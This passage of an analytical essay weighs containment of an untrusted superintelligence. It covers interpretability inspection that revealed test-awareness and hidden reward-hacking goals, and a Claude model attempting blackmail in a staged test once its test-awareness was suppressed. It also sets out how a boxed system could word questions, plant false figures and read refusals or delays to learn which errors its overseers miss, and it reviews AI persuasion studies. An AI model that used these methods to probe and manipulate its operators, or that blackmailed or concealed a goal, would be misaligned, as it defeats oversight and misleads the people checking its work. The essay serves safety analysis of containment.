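where *h*<sub>*ℓ*, *t*</sub> is the list at layer *ℓ* and position *t*, and *h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> is the last layer's list at the same or a later position *t*′. They average over positions and over a thousand text samples, which removes effects peculiar to one text. To read the model, they multiply its current list by *J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> and apply the model's usual step for turning its last list into words. The result is a ranking of words that the model is disposed to say, including words it never writes.

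The ranking reflects patterns that the model uses to reach its answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" partway through the processing. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

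The best argument for inspection comes from a staged scenario in which a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the text. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the internal patterns for words of this kind, the share of runs in which the model stated that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still refused in the great majority of runs, often on ethical grounds. Recognising the test therefore explained only part of its good behaviour, which nobody could have learned just by counting refusals.

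The lens also revealed traces of goals that researchers had deliberately trained into models. One model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 even on unrelated prompts, such as a request to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal, and an older technique, the logit lens, missed both words in the model that had it. Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" when that model received ordinary coding requests, but not when it received prompts on other subjects, so an inspector who tried only other subjects would have missed the problem. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, which someone inspecting an untrusted system would not.

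The lens has large blind spots. It can directly name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it lists concepts without showing how they relate. Its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The patterns it picks out account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and the model can use well-practised skills without them. For example, when researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" internally, the model named the wrong language but kept writing fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that monitoring these patterns is enough. Harmful behaviour might also become automatic and leave no trace in them.

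Other tools have different weaknesses. A linear probe takes little compute, but it detects only a concept the researcher has chosen, and it may find information the model holds but does not use. Sparse dictionaries split the activity into many features without a list of concepts beforehand, but training them takes a lot of compute, and someone must then work out what each feature means. Some newer methods describe internal activity in sentences, but these descriptions can include things that are not there.

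Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings about the J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public parameters. His review appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Nanda expects the lens to be moderately useful in audits, mainly for suggesting hypotheses, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He says basically no existing technique can reliably flag everything important.

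### Inspection that can only stop the machine

These results support inspecting today's models more than inspecting an untrusted superintelligence, which might be able to defeat the lens. Even then, an alarming result would usually be more credible than a reassuring one, because a hostile system trying to get out has little reason to look dangerous. This suggests a compromise in which an automatic monitor examines the running computation and can only stop the run. People would see one bit, whether the run was stopped, and a hostile system would usually gain little by triggering a stop.

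This would suit a laboratory that only wants its alloy, but it would not help anyone decide whether a system is safe to release. Yampolskiy has argued that people should never release a boxed AI. Chalmers is not sure he agrees. He thinks someone will probably build an unconfined AI smarter than humans eventually, and that it would presumably be better if the first one were benign. To choose a benign one, people would need evidence about what it is trying to do, and much of that evidence is inside the machine. Babcock and colleagues, who want containment for testing, would need the same evidence.

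A complete ban on inspecting the code makes sense only if nobody intends to let the system out. Otherwise people will have to inspect the code at some point, and the risk will depend largely on how well the system can predict their reactions.

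## What could a superintelligence learn about people by choosing its own questions?

A boxed system can have an innocent reason to ask questions. *Querying the User*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the usual reason, which is that users leave things out because they do not know what is relevant or which terms to use. In the alloy laboratory, nobody may have thought to mention that fitters tighten the bolts by hand. A system whose only goal was to design a good bolt would ask how they are tightened, and a hostile system could ask in the same words. Operators therefore can't identify dangerous queries by checking whether they seem reasonable.

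No published work seems to argue for a ban on queries about humans in quite this form. The argument has to combine results from learning theory on how much a learner gains by choosing its data with warnings in the AI safety literature against letting a system model people at all.

### How one query leaks

Suppose the system asks, "How hard do fitters tighten a bolt by hand?" Somebody has to read the question before anyone can answer it, and the system chose the words. To request the same number while giving the reader a reason to hurry, it could have written, "To prevent a failure that might kill passengers, I need to know how hard fitters tighten a bolt by hand."

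*How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* (2022), an essay from a training programme for alignment researchers, warns for this reason that a boxed AI can use every channel between it and the researchers studying it to influence them. The essay describes Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose conversations with the language model LaMDA convinced him that it was "a sweet kid". He published confidential information about it and lost his job, even though LaMDA was probably not trying to achieve anything.

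The wording of a system's questions matters even if the system has no wish to escape. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that any system whose goals involve its users has, by default, an incentive to influence them. A system that follows instructions will expect to succeed more often if the instructions are easier. An alloy that survives 650 °C is easier to design than one that survives 700 °C, so the system has a reason to ask "Would 650 °C be enough?" in whatever way makes a "yes" most likely.

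The reply is another leak, because it gives the system information on a topic it chose. The operators may have removed every mention of their staff from the handbook they loaded into the box, but if they then answer a question about the staff, they put back the information the system was missing.

Refusing to answer also reveals information. If the system thought there was a one per cent chance of a refusal, a refusal gives it log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information. It also suggests that the operators have a rule and what they are worried about. If the system ranked a hundred topics from harmless to sensitive, it could find where the rule begins with seven well-chosen queries. The operators could prevent this by giving it a full list of forbidden topics at the start, but the list would reveal their worries.

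Delays are easier to deal with. When a laboratory that normally replies in two minutes takes an hour, somebody has probably consulted a colleague. A system that can time replies to the nearest minute could get up to 5.9 bits of information from a delay of at most an hour. Releasing all replies at the same time each day would remove most of that information.

### What choosing is worth

In some simple cases, learning theorists have worked out exactly how much a learner gains by choosing its own questions. For example, a manager might approve a recipe if its estimated risk of failure is below a single threshold and reject it otherwise. The system is trying to find that threshold to within 0.001 on a risk scale from 0 to 1.

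A passive learner relies on the manager's past decisions. The threshold lies between the riskiest recipe he approved and the safest one he rejected, so only those two decisions matter. If past recipes were spread evenly over the scale, it would take about 1,000 of them for neighbouring cases to typically be 0.001 apart. An active learner can ask about a risk of 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range that could contain the threshold, so after ten questions it is 1/1,024 wide.

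*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) gives the general rule that a passive learner needs on the order of 1/*ε* labelled examples to get its error rate below *ε*, while an active learner needs on the order of log(1/*ε*). For an error rate of one in a million, the passive learner needs roughly a million examples and the active learner needs roughly twenty questions.

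Greater intelligence alone does not close this gap. If the manager approved a recipe with a risk of 0.30, rejected one at 0.40 and never saw anything in between, every threshold between those numbers fits his record equally well. A more intelligent learner would need other information about him to narrow the range. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that an active learner can use log₂ *m* + 1 requests to match what any passive method achieves with *m* labelled examples of a threshold. For 1,024 examples, that is eleven requests.

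The same idea works when the possibilities don't lie on a line. Course material from the University of Washington describes generalized binary search, in which the learner always asks the question that splits the remaining possibilities most evenly. If every split were even, 33 yes-or-no answers would identify one person among eight billion. Real questions rarely split people so evenly. If the larger group always contained 60 per cent of those remaining, the learner might need 45 answers. But a boxed system may only need to identify which of fifty employees is at the terminal, and six answers could be enough.

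People are also inconsistent, which makes all these figures optimistic. If the manager gives his usual answer only three times in four, each answer gives at most 0.19 bits of information about his threshold. Locating it to one part in a thousand would then take at least 53 questions on average. He is also likely to waver most near the threshold, which is where the learner most wants to ask. Choosing the questions still helps, though, because a passive learner faces the same inconsistency.

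### When choosing gains little

A threshold is an unusually favourable case. Suppose instead that the manager says yes only within a band 0.001 wide somewhere on the scale. Each "no" rules out only about one of a thousand possible places for the band. Dasgupta proves that for narrow bands like this, no active learner can do much better than a passive one.

His explanation uses a number called the splitting index, *ρ*. A good question eliminates a large fraction of the pairs of hypotheses that the learner still has to tell apart, whichever answer the learner gets. The splitting index is the fraction that a reasonable supply of questions can guarantee. The learner needs at least about 1/*ρ* answers. For a threshold, *ρ* is one half, but for a very narrow band it is only about *ε*. In the worst case, choosing questions helps little for most of the interesting hypothesis classes that learning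 theorists study.

No matter how well a system chooses its questions, it can't extract every secret. Passwords are an extreme example. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) shows that finding an unknown string of *n* bits can take 2ⁿ − 1 guesses if each reply only confirms or rejects a guess. For a 40-bit password, that is more than a trillion guesses.

Once the learner knows one point inside the manager's band, it can find each edge by repeatedly halving the range where that edge could lie, which takes about twenty questions altogether. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) uses this case to show that one positive example can reduce the number of questions needed from the order of 1/*ε* to the order of log(1/*ε*).

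The hint can come from a different subject. In one of Dasgupta's examples, the data lie on a circle and the unknown rule picks out a tiny slice of it, which is slow to find. He then adds a few points from a second circle, which the same rule always cuts exactly in half. The learner can quickly find where the rule cuts the second circle, which shows where to look on the first. But points on the second circle may be very rare in the data, so a learner that has to pick from existing examples may need an enormous number of them. A system that writes its own questions could make up the points it needs.

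Whether people are more like thresholds or passwords probably depends on what the system is trying to learn. How much risk someone tolerates, or how long he keeps checking, probably varies gradually and shows up in many situations. The one argument that would persuade a particular guard to open the box could be more like a password, but a guard rarely replies with a bare "no". If he hesitates or argues back, the system learns that it is getting closer, which it could not learn from a password prompt.

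There is also an upper limit that no method of choosing can beat. On average, a reply carries at most its entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ bits,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the system gives to each possible reply before it asks. A yes-or-no reply that it considers equally likely to go either way carries one bit. If it is already 99 per cent sure of a "yes", the reply carries only 0.08 bits on average. A hundred yes-or-no replies a day can therefore never average more than a hundred bits, while a handbook of five million characters takes up forty million. Choosing does not widen the channel. It lets the system spend the channel's capacity on what it doesn't yet know.

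A ban on queries protects least against a system that already predicts people well, because such a system has less need to ask. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano discussed a related point in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. Christiano imagined a system that consults a human only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the human would have said. He thought this would be about as safe as always asking, as long as the predictions were good. Yudkowsky worried that the predictions would fail at the critical moments. In his example, the human can see into ten barrels and the AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the human says "red". The AI predicts that the human would also say "red" for the tenth, but it holds white balls.

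They were discussing a system that its builders hope to make safe, but the example also applies to a hostile one. A hostile system would only need to ask about the tenth barrel, and a single reply about it could be more useful to the system than all the rest.

### Learning a hidden state

A person's next answer often depends on something an observer can't see, such as how suspicious he has become. Angluin's best-known result shows that a learner that can choose its questions can work out such hidden states, at least in a simple machine.

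The machine is a finite automaton. It has a fixed number of internal states and reads a sequence one symbol at a time, moving from state to state, then accepts or rejects the sequence. The learner cannot see the states, but it can ask two kinds of question. In a membership query, it asks whether the machine accepts a particular sequence. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete description of the machine and receives either a "yes" or a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the description is wrong. University of Oxford's *DFA learning* describes Angluin's algorithm, L*, which always finds the correct machine. The number of queries grows only as a polynomial in the number of states and the length of the counterexamples.

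For example, suppose a supervisor approves every request for materials except an expensive one that directly follows another expensive one. He has three hidden states, which we might call relaxed, wary and refusing. He approves the first request whether it is cheap or expensive, so his answer doesn't reveal any difference between the two cases. The learner then follows each with an expensive request. He approves it after the cheap one but not after the expensive one, so the two histories must have left him in different states. L* keeps looking for follow-up questions that separate histories in this way. When it has enough of them, it proposes a complete machine.

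No supervisor could say whether a complete description of his own behaviour was correct. Angluin recognises that experts may be unable to answer equivalence queries, and suggests checking the description against random examples instead. A description that is wrong more than a fraction *ε* of the time has a probability of at most (1 − *ε*)^*q* of passing *q* checks. If *ε* is one per cent, 300 checks will reveal an error at least 95 per cent of the time. A boxed system might make such checks during ordinary work by comparing its predictions with what its operators do next. It would still need to ask membership queries, which the ban would prevent. Neither equivalence queries nor membership queries are enough on their own to learn every finite automaton efficiently.

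Angluin also describes a way to learn quickly from corrections. A learner with *N* theories combines them into one guess that follows the majority in every case. If the guess is wrong in some case, at least half the theories were wrong there too, and the learner can discard them. With a million theories, twenty corrections are enough. A boxed system could do something similar without asking a question. It might write "I assume the laboratory rejects any recipe with more than eight per cent cobalt" and wait for someone to correct it.

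None of this gives an estimate of how many questions it would take to learn how a real person behaves. People have far more states than the supervisor in the example, and L* relies on restarting the machine before every test. A person remembers the last question and may become suspicious of the next. Shift changes would give the system new people to question, but each would behave differently.

### Watching people and testing them

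Records show what people did, but manipulation depends on what a particular person will do when told a particular thing, which can be very different. Suppose the laboratory keeps records of 200 recipe reviews, and before half of them someone reminded the reviewer that a deadline was near.

| | Reminded | Not reminded |
|---|---|---|
| Busy months | 72 of 80 approved | 18 of 20 approved |
| Quiet months | 4 of 20 approved | 16 of 80 approved |
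| All reviews | 76 of 100 approved | 34 of 100 approved |

The reminders have no effect on approval. Reviewers approved 90 per cent of recipes in busy months and 20 per cent in quiet ones, with or without a reminder. In the totals, approval is more than twice as common with a reminder only because most reminders went out in busy months. Statisticians write *P*(approve | reminder) = 0.76 for what an observer would see and *P*(approve | do(reminder)) = 0.55 for what would happen if someone sent reminders regardless of the month. The chance of approval would also be 0.55 if no one sent reminders.

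A passive learner could discover this mistake if the records included the month, but not by analyzing the two totals alone. A system that can message the reviewers can check more directly, by reminding a random half of them and comparing the results. It can also write a sentence that appears in no record and test it on the reviewer it wants to influence.

The system can also use its answers to test people, if it later finds out how they reacted. But it usually has to wait for the operators to ask a suitable question and then tell it what they did. If it can ask its own questions, it can decide what to test, on whom and in what order.

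### A question about metal can test a person

In these examples, the system could pursue its goal of learning about people without asking about them, because any answer a person gives is a sample of that person's behaviour.

Suppose the alloy system may ask the laboratory's metallurgist only about metal. It asks, "Since this alloy melts at 1,290 °C, how slowly should it cool?" The true melting point is 1,350 °C. If the metallurgist corrects the figure, he has checked it, or at least knows it well. If he doesn't, the system learns that he can miss an error of 60 °C. If he is consistent and the smallest error he notices is no more than 128 °C, the system could find it to within about one degree in seven questions. This would be very useful to a system that planned to supply an alloy that fails after ten years.

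An operator reading these questions would see only a system that sometimes gets melting points wrong. Restricting the metallurgist to "yes" or "no" would not help much either, because those answers are enough to find a threshold by repeatedly halving the range.

A question is therefore about a human to the extent that the reply depends on the person who gives it. Let *R* be the reply, *F* the physical fact in question and *P* everything about the person that could affect the reply. The conditional mutual information *I*(*R*; *P* | *F*) is the number of bits the reply carries about the person beyond what the fact determines. It is zero if any competent person would type the same digits at the same moment. For "Does this recipe look safe to you?" it could be most of the information in the reply. By this measure the question about cooling is partly about a human, even though it does not mention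 one.

### Reasons to keep out models of people

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives several reasons to be cautious about AI systems that contain models of humans. One is that such a model makes it harder for people to check the system's work. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a city's transit system and produces designs that look good to the people who inspect them. If the AI knows a lot about transport and little about people, this is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good. If it also knows what people find convincing, the designs may only look good. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, for whom a higher score is weaker evidence of knowing the material.

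Some invented figures for the alloy laboratory show how large the effect could be. Suppose one recipe in five is good, and nine out of ten good recipes pass the metallurgist's inspection. If only 5 per cent of bad recipes pass, a recipe that passes has an 82 per cent chance of being good. Now suppose the system has learned which errors the metallurgist misses, so 60 per cent of its bad recipes pass. The chance that a passing recipe is good falls to 27 per cent, even though the metallurgist is working just as carefully as before.

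Kumar and Garrabrant's other reasons apply to mistakes as well as to hostile systems. A system with a good psychological model of its operators could more easily guess what they will overlook or how they will respond, and Kumar and Garrabrant consider human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space". They add that a detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer. A system that predicts people may also end up containing parts that pursue goals of their own, though they think this effect is probably small.

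They concede that keeping human models out doesn't solve the problem of checking. If inspectors reject bad designs and engineers change the system until its designs pass, this process still favours designs that fool the inspectors. They expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only when people step in, not every time the system plans. They do not regard their arguments as decisive.

Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie is a more radical proposal. Bostrom uses "genie" to mean an AI that carries out limited tasks set by its users. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes one that its designers have prevented from modelling minds in more detail than an approved set of models allows. It could still understand matter and technology extremely well. The aims include stopping it from manipulating its programmers, creating simulated people who might suffer, and reasoning about distant superintelligences.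 The restriction should also make it somewhat harder for the system to improve itself.

Building one would be difficult because its designers would need a reliable way to tell when it was modelling a human or something that humans partly affect. Arbital considers having people approve each new subject before the system can model it, but points out that this would require constant vigilance, especially if the system tried to open a new subject involving humans every second, or 86,400 times a day.

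An unnamed commenter on the page doubts that anyone would accept such a large loss of usefulness and thinks the restriction would do little for safety. The commenter argues that if a system is safe only as long as it doesn't think about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. This is a good objection to the genie as a plan for building trustworthy AI, but it has less force against a strict box, whose operators already assume that something may be deeply wrong with the system.

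The behaviorist genie limits what happens inside the machine, which is a problem in a strict box because nobody may look inside. An automatic monitor could stop the run when it detected a model of a person, but its designers would have to know what such a model looks like in a superintelligence. A ban on queries is much cruder, since it removes one source of evidence about people but leaves the system free to think about them. Operators can at least enforce the ban at the box's boundary without understanding how the machine works.

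Arbital also counts the chance to consult users as an advantage of task-based systems, though its list of open problems includes how to stop such a system from manipulating users when it asks them questions.

### How far would the ban have to reach?

A ban on queries "about humans" is easiest to enforce by topic, because a clerk or a simple program could reject any question that mentions people. Such a ban would stop the question about how hard fitters tighten bolts but let through the false melting points, from which a hostile system could learn more about the people it has to deceive.

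The operators could instead forbid every query that a human answers, but the system could still search the maintenance records. Because the records are fixed, it couldn't use them to test a new sentence on anyone. But it could choose which human behaviour to look at, which the ban is meant to prevent. The ban would therefore have to cover both human replies and stored records of what humans do.

An exception for simple facts would be safe mainly in cases where the system didn't need to ask. If the system asks for the density of cobalt, two clerks with the same handbook would give the same number, and a program could strip out differences in timing and format. But someone would have to decide which questions count as simple, and the system could learn from every refusal. If the operators can list the permitted facts in advance, they can load the list into the box before they start the machine,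 so the system wouldn't need to ask for them.

The easiest exception to defend is for instruments such as the testing machine, which needs only three numbers, for sample, temperature and time. If robots mount the samples and the replies arrive on a fixed schedule, the result should depend very little on any person. But each request would still be output from the box, and with a thousand possible values for each number, it can carry about thirty bits to anyone who reads the log.

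Even this would not make the system's knowledge independent of people. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that apparently neutral tasks contain some information about the people who set them, and it is hard to specify a transit system without revealing something about its passengers. Somebody also chose the samples for the testing machine, but the system had no part in that choice, whereas it does choose what to ask the metallurgist. For an untrusted superintelligence, a ban on queries about humans therefore has to cover nearly all queries that humans answer. A ban by topic might be enough for a much weaker system that could not use a question about melting points to test the person reading it.

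## How much does knowledge of people help a system to influence them?

A ban on queries about humans makes sense only if a system that knows more about people can manipulate them more easily. That seems likely, and experiments can test at least parts of this claim about human behaviour. The oldest evidence comes from the AI-box games, which were not proper experiments.

### The AI-box games

Nathan Russell and David McFadzean were the gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's two games of 2002. Each talked to him for at least two hours, then let him out and gave up the small sum he would have paid for a refusal. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three later games in which the gatekeepers offered to pay him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

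Five games are too few to tell whether gatekeepers resist better when they have more to lose, as these results might suggest. If the three wins had fallen at random among the five games, the first two would both have been wins 30 per cent of the time. The gatekeepers also differed. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who wanted to contain a superhuman AI in a box and could not imagine how it might persuade them, but he thought the people who later offered him thousands of dollars were merely curious.

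Justin Corwin played the AI in another 26 games. According to Bloom and Multicore's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, he approached his gatekeepers himself and set no time limit, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers came to him. Bloom and Multicore report only that both men got out in many games but not all.

Yudkowsky's rules forbid the players to reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. He wanted to stop people from reading a winning argument and deciding that it would never have worked on them. His only hint about his method is that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way". The secrecy makes it impossible to tell why he won. He may have relied on understanding people in general, on knowledge of a particular gatekeeper, or on the gatekeeper's reactions as they talked. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Volunteers for such a game may be unusually willing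 to follow a strange argument, and even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample of the population, three wins in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

Other people have since played the game. The gatekeeper lost in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, while in *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. A commenter on the second account suggested that a gatekeeper could commit in advance to answering every offer with the same polite refusal. This would probably work, since an AI that can predict every reply learns nothing from them. But it would work only because the gatekeeper has nothing to do except refuse. The operators of the alloy laboratory have to decide which recipes to cast, so their behaviour must depend on what the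 system tells them.

The games show that a person who feels sure he would never open the box can be wrong, even when the "AI" is only another human. They provide very little evidence of how much the AI player's knowledge of his opponent mattered, because nobody varied that knowledge.

### General, personal and live knowledge

Separating three kinds of knowledge makes it easier to test the assumption behind the ban. General knowledge is about how people tend to react, for example that they check less carefully when a deadline is near. Personal knowledge is what the system knows about one individual before the conversation starts, such as the metallurgist's age or his opinion of cobalt. Live knowledge comes from the person's replies during the conversation and lets the system choose each message based on how he reacted to the last one.

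Only live knowledge resembles what a system gets from a query. Operators can load general and personal knowledge into the box as data, and a ban on queries would not stop the system from using it. The ban's value therefore depends mainly on how much live knowledge adds to the system's influence, but researchers have measured the effect of personal data much more directly than that of live knowledge.

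### What personal data adds

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 900 people to debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

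The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81 per cent higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with the personal data than when it was a human without the data. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the results, ran from 26 to 161 per cent. When GPT-4 with the data and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time. Without the data, GPT-4's advantage over humans was 22 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. Humans were no more persuasive with the data than without it.

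The relevant comparison for the ban is between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it. Salvi and colleagues originally reported a significant difference, but this came from a calculation error, which they fixed in an *Author Correction* (2026). The corrected odds are 49 per cent higher with the data, with an interval from 3 per cent lower to 128 per cent higher. Personal data may have made GPT-4 much more persuasive or made no difference.

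Other evidence suggests that tailoring can work. In seven sub-studies covering marketing, politics and health, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* found that ChatGPT could write effective messages tailored to psychological traits, including personality and moral outlook.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the benefit is real but small. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, typically for nine minutes. The researchers compared participants' final agreement with a political position, rated from 0 to 100, with that of people who had no persuasive conversation.

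Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it. In other conditions, they trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, such as age, party and trust in AI. They also used the same information to help choose among several possible replies. On average, personal data added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Without personal data, the effect was 8.5 points, so adding it made the models about 5 per cent more persuasive.

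The written explanation is especially relevant to the ban, because it is what a system would get by asking "Why do you think that?" before arguing. Receiving the answer made little difference, but the researchers chose the question, and a capable system might have asked a better one.

The two studies do not contradict each other, because the smaller one's wide interval includes a small effect. The format may matter too. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. With so little space, a model can't overwhelm its opponent with facts, so it may gain more from choosing an argument that suits that person.

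### What worked better than personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues tested several other ways to make the models more persuasive, and most of them added more.

| What the researchers changed | Knowledge of people it affected | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the model data about the participant | Personal | 0.43 |
| Told the model to argue with facts and evidence | None | 2.29 |
| Picked replies with a reward model (open-source models) | General, with some live | 2.32 |
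| Picked replies with a reward model (companies' own models) | General, with some live | 0.63 |
| Replaced a 200-word message with a conversation | Live, but also the amount of text | 2.94 (GPT-4o), 3.60 (GPT-4.5) |

The reward model is the closest thing in the study to a better model of people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Its training on other people's conversations gave it general knowledge, but it also read the current conversation before choosing.

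Using a reward model to choose replies raised the open-source models' average effect of 7.3 points by nearly a third. The gain was much smaller for models that large companies had already trained extensively, possibly because their candidate replies were more alike. The open-source models also made more factual claims when the reward model chose their replies, so some of what it had learned about people may have been simply that they respond to a lot of facts.

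The last row of the table comes closest to measuring live knowledge. A single message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by almost three points more. The gain could come from the model responding to what the person says, or from the conversation containing far more than 200 words. A cleaner test would compare ordinary conversations with ones in which the model had to write all its messages beforehand, with the number and length of messages kept the same.

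Another result counts against the value of asking. Hackenburg and colleagues told some models to use deep canvassing, in which a campaigner draws out a person's views before offering any arguments. These models were significantly less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The limit of ten turns may partly explain this, since asking questions left fewer turns for arguing. A boxed system that works with the same people for months would have more time to use what it learned.

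### Persuasion by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing language models with skilled human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants to persuade. On ten British policy questions, ordinary crowd workers moved participants by 4.7 points compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters, four of them former world champions, by 8.3. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had picked the issues and researched them in advance.

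The AI's advantage seems to have come from the length and speed of its replies rather than from understanding people better than all of these experts did. Its average reply was 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. In the second experiment, the researchers limited some of the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. These models were 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted ones and no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

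The restriction did not reduce what the models knew about people, and they had about as many replies to learn from (conversations averaged 6.4 turns, against 6.5 without the restriction). The main difference was that they gave less information, with the number of checkable claims per conversation falling from about 37 to about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. That is only a correlation, but together with the effect of the restriction it makes the amount of information the most likely explanation.

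The coaching gave the debaters the kind of feedback that a hostile system would want from queries. Forty-three debaters spent two four-hour sessions with transcripts that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point. They then improved by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have helped at all. A superintelligence could presumably learn more from the same feedback, but the result suggests that knowing what has worked on people does not automatically make someone much more persuasive.

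The AI's advantage extended to a decision about real money. In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

A boxed system could persuade operators through the number of claims it makes without asking them anything, because it could include many claims in a long answer to an operator's question. Keeping answers short would probably protect operators from this kind of persuasion better than banning the system's questions.

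### A guard is not a survey participant

The participants in these studies had nothing to guard, had not been told to resist persuasion, and lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy. An operator who expects manipulation and has strict rules about what he may do would probably be harder to persuade. The AI-box gatekeepers were closer to his situation because they had resolved to refuse, but they knew that giving in would not be dangerous.

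Another difference favours the system: an operator may talk to it every day for months, while the political conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Such fading would help against a plan that needs an operator to stay persuaded for a year, but not if he had already opened the box.

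A small average effect can also include a large effect on a few people, who may be the ones who matter most to a hostile system. Suppose personal data made an argument 20 points more effective on one person in fifty and no more effective on anyone else. The average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025. A political campaign could reasonably ignore such an effect, but it would be very useful to a system that needs help from only one of fifty employees.

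The systems in these studies were also far from superintelligent. Personal data may have helped them only a little because people's opinions do not depend much on arguments that suit them personally, or because the models were bad at finding such arguments. In the second case, the benefit should grow as models improve. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that there are hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded. Such limits would also restrict what a superintelligence could gain, but the experiments cannot show where they lie.

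Finally, all of these experiments measured changes of opinion or donations, whereas a hostile system may only need a mistake to go unnoticed. A bad recipe can get past the metallurgist in the alloy laboratory without changing his mind about anything. Participants in the 2026 study were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied. A system that wanted to mislead them would hardly have needed to study them first. A metallurgist with a handbook catches many errors, so knowing which ones he misses is much more valuable to such a system. The case for banning queries is therefore stronger where operators rely on an expert's checks than where they only fear a persuasive argument.

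## Does learning only from given examples avoid the problem?

A system can learn a lot about people without asking questions if its operators give it enough to read. Unsupervised learning means finding structure in data that nobody has labelled with correct answers. Language models do this mainly by predicting the next word of a text.

Suppose the alloy laboratory trains a system on a maintenance manual that contains the sentence "Fitters tighten the bolt by hand." The training program shows the system the first five words, and the system gives a probability to every word it knows, perhaps 0.2 to "hand". The program then looks up the real next word and calculates the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the system gave to that word. Here the loss is 1.61. The program changes each of the system's parameters slightly in whichever direction would have made the loss smaller. If the system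 later gives "hand" a probability of 0.25, its loss on that word falls to 1.39. Over a text of *T* words, the program tries to reduce the average loss,

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *x*ₜ is the word at position *t*. Nobody has to mark the predictions, because the text itself contains the answers.

Learning only from given examples prevents the leaks that queries cause. The system's probabilities go only to the program that calculates the loss, so nobody reads a message that the system worded, and the system learns nothing from a reply or refusal. It also can't choose what to read, so if the manual leaves out the night shift, it can't request the missing chapter.

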